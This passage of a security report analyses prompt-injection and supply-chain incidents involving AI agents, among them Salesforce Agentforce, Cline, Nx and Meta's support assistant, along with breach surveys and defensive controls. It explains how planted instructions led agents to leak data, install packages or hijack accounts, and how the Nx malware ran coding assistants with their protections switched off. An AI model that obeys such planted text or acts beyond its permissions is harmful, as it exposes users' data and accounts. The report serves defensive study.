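The most important case disclosed since then is probably SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. The attacker plants an instruction in a lead, a record about a possible customer. According to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the instruction stays there until an employee asks the agent to process the record. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent, which can read other customer data, could leak it through the domain name system, which computers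 use to look up internet addresses. If a program looks up a name that contains stolen text, whoever runs the server for that domain receives the text, even if the program never opens a web page.

A company that had blocked outside links and images after EchoLeak might have overlooked this route. Researchers found SalesBleed, as they did EchoLeak and GitLost, and the reports name no victims.

Criminals are trying similar attacks, however. Zscaler found live websites with hidden text that tells AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). In October Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). That month Forever Security also described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was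 meant to make OpenAI's coding agent install a malicious package (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). Finding these instructions doesn't show that any agent followed them.

### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant managed on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent, running on Claude, to read each new issue and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title was included directly in the model's input. The agent could read the project's code and run commands on the temporary machine GitHub provided for the job.

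In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan found that a title could get the agent to install a package chosen by the attacker, which could then run any code. When he tested this on his own copy of the project, the model followed the instruction every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, against which attacks had the lowest success rate per attempt in the Gray Swan contest. One possible reason for the difference is that coding agents often have to install packages, so the request looked like part of the job.

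The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. An attacker could get around these limits through the cache, where GitHub keeps copies of packages so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The agent's job shared a cache with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. The attacker could replace the genuine copies with altered ones, which the nightly job would load and run. That job had publishing credentials that worked for ordinary releases as well as test versions.

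The path from the title to a public release has six steps by Dehghantanha and Homayoun's measure (model, command, cache, nightly job, credential, release), twice as many as the path from a ticket to a refund in the support assistant. The extra steps gave little protection because every stage accepted the previous stage's output. Someone reviewing the agent's permissions would probably have missed the path, because the cache wasn't listed among them.

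Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and says he got no useful reply to several further messages. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the developers removed the agent and began replacing their credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed active. A day later, an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

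At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for a line that installed the OpenClaw assistant. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

Both first-hand accounts describe this sequence, but neither proves that the person who published the release got the token by planting text in an issue. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the issue agent the most obvious entry point. He calls the connection with the release a presumption. Cline's account describes how an attacker could have stolen the token but does not identify the attack that was used.

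The estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. Neither Cline nor Khan gives a count. The "millions of developers" in Khan's article are those whom a malicious update to Cline's editor extension could have affected, but the attacker never changed that extension.

People who installed the release were victims in a limited sense, since they got OpenClaw, an assistant they hadn't asked for. Cline describes it as legitimate software that poses no security risk. That description is generous, because OpenClaw has hundreds of security advisories, but installing it isn't the same as running it or connecting it to anyone's accounts. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

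Cline concluded that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Developers can make the same mistake with conventional automation. On 1 September 2026, attackers hid commands in at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes that they posted to 61 public projects. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that the commands run only if a project's automation pastes the text directly into a command, and researchers found evidence of this in two cases. Developers can prevent it by passing the text separately as data, as they do to prevent SQL injection, but there is no equivalent fix for a model.

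### Nx: borrowing the developer's assistant

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). In August 2025 its developers added automation with the same flaw that attackers looked for in the September 2026 campaign. BeyondMachines reports that an attacker proposed a change to the project with a specially written title, used it to steal the npm publishing token, and published eight malicious versions. No AI model was involved up to this point.

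The malicious versions of Nx ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and also checked for a command-line AI assistant (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q). If it found one, it told the assistant to look for secrets too. These assistants normally ask before doing anything risky, but the script started them with an option that turned the protections off, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025).

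This kind of assistant runs under the developer's account on the computer, so it can open the same files as the developer. It is also already logged in to the AI provider, often through an account that the developer or an employer pays for. The attacker therefore didn't need an account with any of the three providers, and the request looked to the provider like one from a regular customer.

The installation script already ran under the developer's account, so the assistants gave the malware no new access. The malware could have searched the same files with ordinary code, as malware has done for decades. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the technique to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs that are already on a machine. Using an assistant probably helps the attacker avoid detection, because security software can recognise known search code, but a request in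 English can be worded in many ways, and coding assistants routinely open many files.

In EchoLeak, the assistant treated instructions in a stranger's email as if they came from its user. In the Nx attack, a program running as the user sent the assistants instructions through the channel meant for the user. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could have obeyed them, although it might have refused because the request looked suspicious.

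The Nx attack leaked over 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files, according to a count by Wiz that BeyondMachines reports. Datadog Security Labs reports over 2,000 different secrets, a broader category than GitHub tokens, and says attackers then used stolen tokens to make thousands of private projects public. The malicious versions were available for just over five hours according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, or four hours according to a summary of Nx's own account (Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*). None of these figures separates the secrets the AI assistants found from those the rest of the script found, so the attack is weak evidence about how much AI tools help a thief.

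### Meta: more than 20,000 Instagram accounts

The clearest case with many victims came to light in early June 2026. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March. Attackers used a network service to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the account's email address. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the method, which had been circulating on Telegram for months.

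The attackers talked to the assistant directly, as any user could, rather than hiding an instruction in an email or a web page, and it changed accounts for people who didn't own them. The system should have checked that the person asking was the owner before making the change. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports from the company's breach notice that the affected accounts had no two-factor authentication, a second check at login such as a code sent to a phone. Tangermann had earlier suggested that the attackers could complete that check after changing the address. The breach notice is probably more reliable, since it came later and from Meta. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, gives the total number of affected accounts.

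A web form that changed email addresses without checking ownership would have been just as easy to abuse, and criminals have long talked call-centre employees into making the same change. Unlike the assistant, however, an employee handles one caller at a time and may grow suspicious of the fifth similar request in an hour.

### Confused deputies in the browser

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem. In cross-site request forgery, someone logged in to their bank visits an attacker's web page, which makes the browser send the bank a request for a transfer. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the customer is logged in, so the bank receives a valid request from a valid session. The attacker never learns the password or sees the cookie. The browser is the confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was at Tymshare.

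The usual defence is to put a random value in the bank's transfer form and reject any request that lacks it. The attacker's page can make the browser send a request, but the browser doesn't let that page read the bank's form, so the attacker can't supply the value. Browsers can also withhold the cookie when a request comes from another site. Both methods work because the browser tracks which site each page came from.

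A model keeps no such record. Suppose the retailer gave its support assistant a secret code to include with every legitimate refund request. If a planted instruction caused the assistant to request a refund, the assistant would include the code then too, because it would be making the same kind of request. The code would help only if it never passed through the model. For example, an employee could click "approve" on a screen that sends the code, the amount and the recipient straight to the payment service. Text in a ticket could still cause the assistant to request a refund, but an employee would have to approve it.

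The attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. To forge a bank transfer, the attacker must write the exact request the bank's software accepts. An attacker who writes to an assistant can describe a goal and leave the details to the model. In GitLost, for instance, the attacker didn't need to see the private projects in advance.

### Why the records look normal

A refund caused by a planted instruction leaves the same entry in the payment service's records as a legitimate one. At Meta, an address change made for an attacker presumably also looked like a legitimate one in the records, because the support assistant was meant to make such changes.

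Security teams often look for stolen credentials by watching for an unfamiliar location, an odd hour or an unusual amount of data. These signs are less useful here, because the assistant works from its usual servers at all hours and its tasks vary. When attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If the retailer's assistant pays 10,000 refunds a month, ten of them because of planted instructions, a detector that flags 90% of the bad refunds and 1% of the good ones would flag nine bad refunds and about 100 good ones.

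An investigator can tell the two kinds of refund apart by the text the model read. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, observes that many teams don't record an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to work out what it did and why. RK recommends logging what the agent read, which tools it called and with what values, and why. With such a log, an investigator who found one bad refund could search other tickets for similar wording.

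The model's stated reason is the least reliable item on that list. If a planted instruction has misled the model, its explanation may repeat the attacker's story, such as that the customer was entitled to a refund. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that an attacker might cover their tracks, so a reviewer can't assume the logs are accurate. An agent that can run commands, as Cline's could, may be able to alter any log on its own machine, so the company needs to store the log where the agent can't write. Full logs also contain copies of every email and ticket the agent read, which gives the company more private data to protect.

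### What the fixes removed

| Case | What the fix removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The demonstrated way of getting data out of Copilot | Copilot still reads outsiders' email alongside internal files |
| Cline | The issue agent, the shared cache in publishing jobs and long-lived npm tokens | Users still depend on the security of Cline's release process |
| Nx | The malicious versions and the stolen publishing token | Copied secrets still worked until their owners replaced them, and assistants still run with developers' permissions |
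| Meta | The flaw that let strangers take over accounts | An assistant that can change accounts still needs a reliable check of who is asking |

RK argues that a better model would not fix such problems, because they lie in the surrounding system. That seems largely right for Nx and Meta. It is too strong for prompt injection in general, since changing the model halved the average attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests of DB-GPT. But none of these four fixes depended on making a model that attackers could not persuade.

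Cline went furthest by removing the agent that read strangers' text. Its developers now have to sort new issues without it, and they say any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. This would block the path through the cache, but GitLost shows that an agent with only read access can still leak whatever it can read.

Microsoft can't copy that solution, because customers bought Copilot to read their email. Microsoft could stop Copilot from retrieving confidential files in the same session as a message from an unknown sender, but an employee who asked for help answering a new customer would then get a worse draft.

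## Surveys, incident records and expert judgement

Case reports don't show how many organisations suffer such attacks. Security companies publish surveys that seem to answer this, and IBM and Verizon each publish an annual report on actual breaches. The share of organisations that told researchers AI had caused them a security problem ranges from a fifth to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

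### Acting without sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to the article's summary, 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 10 markets and came from Illumio, which sells software for dividing a network into isolated segments.

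The 70% reported that their AI could now decide or do some things alone for which it would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, which is a narrower claim than the summary suggests. The retailer would qualify if its assistant could now close resolved tickets on its own, even if staff still approved every refund. When Illumio asked about particular jobs, only 32% of respondents were comfortable with unsupervised AI for security investigations, 29% for deploying code changes and 26% for granting or revoking access.

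Darktrace, another security company, asked about AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. Only 14% of respondents let AI act independently there, and 70% required a person's approval. This is compatible with Illumio's figure of 70%, because Illumio asked whether some approvals had disappeared over a year, while Darktrace asked how one department worked now. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a differently worded question, to which over half of 3,600 decision-makers answered that their AI could act on its own.

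The auditing figure depends on wording too. When Illumio asked respondents whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% said yes, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. An investigator needs to be able to audit nearly every action, but many companies might be unable to do that for their conventional programs or employees either. Without comparable figures for those, the 49% doesn't establish that agents are harder to audit.

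### What counts as an incident

In the same survey, 76% of organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. The most common, reported by 35%, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. Fewer reported that AI had connected to systems without security approval (26%), accessed data it shouldn't have (24%) or caused an unauthorised action (24%).

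Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents, worked with the research firm EMA on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29% of those cases had a measurable effect on the business. If the 29% refers to organisations, about 19% of the sample reported such an effect.

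*AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026) gives the highest figure, with 98% of surveyed organisations reporting a "disruptive agent-related incident". The data security company Rubrik supported the survey. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, and reports that 95% of their companies had seen insider risk from AI agents.

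| Sponsor | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
| Trellix | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% |
| Illumio | Any AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Illumio | AI accessing data it should not have | 24% |
| Cequence | An out-of-scope action with measurable business impact | About 19% |

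None of these categories requires an attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has acted out of scope, and so has one that followed a planted instruction. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers have exploited AI systems, although a mistake can reveal excessive permissions that an attacker could also use.

The term "agent" is no more precise than "incident". Illumio's question about approvals concerned "AI", but the article's summary changed this to "agents". In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range would group a company where one employee had tried an unapproved assistant with a company that had 100 agents connected to its databases.

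### Who answers and who pays

People's confidence in their own controls is weak evidence that the controls exist. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have excessive permissions, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Answers may also vary with seniority. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives thought AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents.

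Respondents also can't report what they haven't seen. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of respondents could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. A company with no logs may honestly report no incidents. If it then installs monitoring, it may report more incidents even as its security improves.

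The sponsors sell remedies for the problems their surveys identify. Okta, which sells identity software, calls identity infrastructure "both the problem and the solution". Illumio's vice president Raghu Nandakumara responded to the 2026 results by recommending strict limits on what agents can reach. He had also recommended microsegmentation, which Illumio sells, in the company's *Global study exposes critical gap between cyberattack detection and containment*.

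A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answer goes in the headline. But Illumio also reported that only 27% of respondents said the most advanced AI had made segmentation more important, a result that doesn't help its sales. The advice may also be right regardless of who pays for it.

### Interviews about actual breaches

IBM's annual report covers organisations that have had a breach, so it is more than an opinion survey. For the latest edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The study still relied on what people said in interviews, 3,558 of them according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the report.

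IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defined a breach as any event that potentially put confidential records at risk, even without proof of theft, but it included only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. It would therefore exclude an incident in which an AI assistant paid a few hundred false refunds without exposing any records.

In the 2026 edition, 21% of the organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% does not apply to companies in general. If one company in ten had a breach in a given year, 21% of those would be about 2% of all companies. The rise from 13% is hard to interpret because the researchers recruit different organisations each year, and more of them may now have AI systems to attack.

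Another widely quoted figure, from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), is the share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware. The victims may have had no AI systems of their own, so the figure does not measure attacks on AI systems.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This sounds conclusive, but only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so going without was normal. The figures can be combined to compare the two groups:

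- **With controls:** (0.21 × 0.08) / 0.40 ≈ 4% had an AI-related breach.
- **Without controls:** (0.21 × 0.92) / 0.60 ≈ 32% had one.

The direction of the difference is plausible, but its eightfold size is not reliable because the two questions measure different things. A company may have had some access controls without having "proper" ones, and someone whose AI system has just been breached is more likely to call its controls inadequate. Companies that control access to their models probably take other precautions too, which could explain part of the difference.

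The most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from the systems surrounding the AI, much as Van Tuyl argued from his firm's tests. Prompt injection was less common but cost more, at $5.89 million on average compared with $4.37 million for compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces.

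Those averages rest on few cases. Since 21% of 602 is about 126 organisations, each of the leading causes affected about 34, and prompt injection fewer. The Ponemon researchers warned in the 2025 edition that their sampling was not scientific, that they could not calculate margins of error, and that the sample probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes.

### Records of breaches across all software

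The latest edition of Verizon's report is based on records of 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, according to Current Analysis' *Adversaries Weaponize AI in Stealth Attacks by Targeting Points of Exposure* (2026). The data are from 2025 and predate the newest models.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, a 60% increase, which implies a share of about 30% the year before. The figure depends on what "involved" covers. A supplier may have lost its customers' tokens, as Salesloft did, or may only have sold a product with a flaw. Still, the figure covers breaches of all kinds, so it is a useful baseline for cases involving AI suppliers. Dependence on suppliers was already a large part of the conventional attack surface.

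In these records, how often attackers exploit software flaws also depends on which stage of an attack is counted. Attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports, from the same data, that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges did not involve exploiting a flaw. An attacker may need a flaw to get in and then use existing permissions to go further.

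Verizon's findings on AI are mainly about what employees do. Its release says in one place that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45% of employees, and in another that frequent use of AI tools, which includes approved ones, rose from 15% to 45%. Current Analysis adds that 67% of the users connected from non-corporate accounts on company devices. If the 45% covers all frequent users, about 30% of employees were using AI through such accounts, which still sends a lot of company data to unvetted suppliers.

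### Where surveys and cases agree and conflict

Surveys, breach studies and published cases all indicate that ordinary access is a major weakness. IBM's interviewees most often blamed connected software and cloud settings, and the attackers in the Drift and LiteLLM cases relied on stolen credentials. The finding that only a third of organisations give agents least-privilege access also fits the GitLost case, in which an agent answering public issues could read private projects.

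Vendor surveys and incident records conflict over how often AI-specific attacks occur. In the surveys, between 65% and 98% of organisations reported that an agent had caused trouble or acted out of scope. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) finds relatively few documented operational incidents in which attackers used AI-specific methods. It cites earlier research showing that attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing, credential theft and supply chain attacks. Both findings could be accurate if most of the problems reported in the surveys were mistakes and near misses.

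IBM's figure for prompt injection is harder to reconcile with the public record. EchoLeak, GitLost and SalesBleed were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims, whereas IBM's interviewees described prompt injection breaches that cost millions. Victims may have told Ponemon in confidence about breaches they never made public, or some interviewees may have used "prompt injection" loosely for any attack that involved a chatbot. Deciding between these explanations would require records of what the models read and did.

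### Which reports vendors will accept

Researchers' findings often become public records only after a vendor accepts them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. These policies set out how outsiders can report a flaw and which flaws the company will consider. The sample left out companies, such as retailers, that only put a chatbot on their website.

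Of the 264 companies, 36% had no channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among policies that took a position, 91% accepted problems defined by a conventional security goal, such as preventing unauthorised access to data. The share was 90% for extracting a copy of a model, 71% for prompt injection, 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and 17% for hallucination. The 71% for prompt injection represents at most 34 companies, or about 13% of the sample.

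A policy that doesn't mention prompt injection may still cover it. For example, a report that a support assistant reveals other customers' addresses describes a data leak, whatever the cause. Piao and colleagues describe this as an outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks data is a vulnerability whether it exploits SQL or a language model. This view is sensible for deciding what to fix, but causes are harder to count if the vendor files both kinds of report as "unauthorised data access".

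The team also linked 47 of the companies to 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection with contributions from journalists, researchers and users. Most of these incidents concerned harmful or false content, whereas vendors' policies and academic papers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Vendors generally addressed AI vulnerabilities in their policies after academics had studied them and related incidents had occurred.

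The mismatch comes partly from how people collect incidents. A journalist can see and screenshot an offensive answer, but can't see a note planted in the memory of a company's agent. The database can therefore show which problems reach the public, but the fact that it contains few security incidents doesn't mean they are rare.

### What a record of an agent incident needs

Pustozerova and a co-editor collected the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what to record when someone compromises an AI agent. Their September 2026 proposal treats such an incident as a sequence of steps. A report that includes only the user's request and the final answer may leave out the step where the attacker gained control.

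They recommend recording the messages, the agent's level of autonomy, the tools and skills it had (with their versions), each tool call, and every time the agent reads or writes memory. They also recommend recording which agent delegated work to which, and across what trust boundary.

| What happened | What the company did not record | What investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket planted a note in memory, and the assistant used it a week later | Who caused the note and when the assistant read it | An unjustified refund to a customer who planted nothing |
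| An intake agent passed a planted instruction to a refund agent | Where the request originated | A valid request from one internal agent to another |
| A misleading description led an agent to an attacker's tool | Which tool the agent called and what it sent | Customer data in an outsider's hands, with no sign of a break-in |

An investigator could reasonably classify these as customer fraud, excessive permissions and an ordinary data leak. Each label is partly right, but a count based on such labels would include no AI-specific attacks. A company that can't tell an agent's actions from a person's may also make the opposite error and blame the agent for an employee's mistake.

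Better records would change the statistics even if attackers did nothing different. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agent incidents in a year begin with a planted instruction, and investigators can identify 20 of them. The published share is 2%, although the true share is 10%. If the numbers of incidents and attacks stay the same the next year but better logs let investigators identify 60, the published share rises to 6%.

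The law doesn't yet require these details. The EU's AI Act provides for logging throughout a system's lifetime and keeping the logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An attacker who built up false memories gradually could remain undetected until the earliest logs were gone. The main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, and a shop's support assistant would probably fall outside that category.

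Full incident records may reveal trade secrets as well as private data, and attackers may target the reporting system to get both. The experts also did not settle whether a report should let others reproduce an incident or mainly serve as evidence in court. Reproducing an incident might require a copy of the system's memory and every tool as they were at the time, which a company may be unwilling to share.

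### Asking experts instead

Where incident counts are this incomplete, researchers can ask experts for estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 risks and explained their ratings, read each other's explanations, and could then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, and the explanations help separate real disagreement from confusion over definitions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the results.

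The experts rated severity over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

Experts estimated that, if organisations adopted pragmatic safeguards, the chance of catastrophe would be above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. The security of AI systems themselves was one of the 24 but not one of the five, so its estimate was between about 5% and 10%. "Weapons and cyberattacks" sounds similar but concerns people using AI to attack others.

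The retailer can't use this ranking to divide its security budget, because the experts were judging harm to society on a scale that reaches a million deaths. A breach costing $4.99 million, IBM's average figure, could ruin a small company and would still be far below the study's threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the probabilities summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

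Across the risks, experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Nandakumara, commenting on Illumio's survey, takes nearly the opposite position on agents inside companies, saying "the vendor is never the answer". He thinks the business leader who approved an agent should be accountable for what it does, and the security chief for limiting its access. He adds that British and Australian financial regulators already expect companies to name an accountable person.

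Part of the disagreement comes from combining different kinds of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues define it by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. If a planted instruction causes the support assistant to pay a refund, the model's developer could have made the model harder to mislead, but the retailer set the refund limit. The retailer remains responsible for that limit even if the developer is held responsible for the model. Holding the developer responsible also requires it to accept reports about the model, but more than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel to receive them.

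## Official guidance: which conventional controls carry over

The retailer is responsible for its assistant's refund limit, but official guidance doesn't specify one. Most of that guidance is voluntary, and much of it recommends controls that security teams already use. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the six-agency guidance of May 2026 as the first from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to deal specifically with agents. The guidance's main advice, as summarised in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

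An organisation that took this literally would not connect a support assistant to customer records or payments. The retailer has already connected one, so it needs to know which of its existing controls still work.

### Inventories, signatures and pinned versions

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, their versions and suppliers, and the dependencies between them. When attackers publish a malicious version of a package, a company can search its SBOMs for that version instead of asking every team whether they use it. This shortens the time between the warning and the cleanup, though it doesn't block the attack.

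SBOMs cover much of an AI deployment unchanged, because gateways, agent frameworks and MCP servers are ordinary software. Models and datasets need extra fields, such as what a model was trained on. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added such fields in 2023 and 2024, but filling them in depends on the supplier. A retailer that rents a model can record its name, but usually can't find out what was in the training data. It also never receives the model file, so it can't compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

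From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. An SBOM that listed only those could have missed LiteLLM on Callum McMahon's computer, because an MCP plugin had fetched it.

Signing carries over too. A developer signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since. Signing works as well for a model as for a package, but a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned documents and then signs it, the signature is still valid. A signature also gives little protection if attackers can steal the signing key along with the publishing credentials.

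Pinning fixes the exact version of a component. It works unchanged for packages and downloaded skills, and it kept the malware out of LiteLLM's official gateway image. However, pinned software misses security fixes until someone updates it, which is a serious drawback for a product like n8n, where researchers often find new flaws.

Pinning needs adapting for services that a supplier runs. The operator of a remote MCP server, like that of any web service, can change what a tool does at any time. The operator can also change the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. The retailer could save an approved copy of each description and block the tool if the text changes, but this wouldn't detect new code behind an unchanged description.

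Supplier contracts carry over with additions. An ordinary contract can require a supplier to report breaches quickly and to delete data when the contract ends. The retailer would also want a model provider to give notice before the model changes and a commitment on whether the retailer's tickets will become training data. A contract may get a supplier to act sooner, though it can't stop an attacker. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation of the Salesforce tokens.

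### Components that an agent picks while it works

An inventory describes a system at one moment, usually before the system runs. For the travel agent that installed a package recommended by a blog, an inventory made in advance would list the model and the search tool, but it couldn't list the blog, the package or anything the package brought with it. Yang and colleagues point out that installing a tool often installs auxiliary packages, and that common package managers let these run code during installation. A malicious package can therefore act before the agent uses the tool.

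An organisation can adapt by listing permitted sources instead of individual components, such as an internal package registry that its staff maintain. The software around the agent can also write an inventory as the agent works, recording each package's version and hash and the page that led the agent to it. The inventory wouldn't prevent the first infection, but an investigator could use it to find other agents that had installed the same package.

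Neither approach helps much with text. A company can compare a package's hash with the one its publisher lists, but a customer's ticket has no correct version to compare it with. A record of every ticket the assistant has read is useful after an attack, but unlike a list of approved packages, it gives the retailer no basis for refusing a new ticket.

### Lending an agent a login

NIST has several projects on agent identity, none of them binding on a private company. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a proposed demonstration using commercially available technology. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre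 that runs the project, lists it as still soliciting comments, with a draft project description to follow. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which some recent NIST documents use in place of "AI".)

NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reviews the comments and describes mostly old mistakes, such as sharing passwords with agents, giving them keys that never expire, and letting them run under a user's own account. The consequences are easiest to see in a single task, such as an employee asking an agent to look up order 1234.

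If an employee lends an agent her login, the order system can't distinguish the agent from her. The agent can open every record that she can, and the log attributes everything it does to her. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because of instructions on a web page. The log records this as a legitimate export by the employee. The agent's access also continues after the task, until the employee's session ends or she changes her password.

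With a short-lived token for one task, the process is different:

1. The agent proves its own identity to the authorisation server, the program that issues the company's tokens. One way is SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs cryptographic identities.
2. The agent presents a token that shows the employee has signed in, and asks to act on her behalf.
3. The server checks the company's policy and issues a new token. The token names both the employee and the agent, and is valid for five minutes, for the order system only, and only for reading order 1234.
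4. The order system checks these details before returning the order. It would refuse a request for the customer list.
5. The log records that the agent acted for the employee, and the token expires.

This process mostly uses established standards. Darinor traces the token with two names to RFC 8693, an internet standard published in January 2020. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe permissions as narrow as a single order. Adapting these standards means issuing a token for each task, whereas many companies issue one broad token at setup. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation (2026)).

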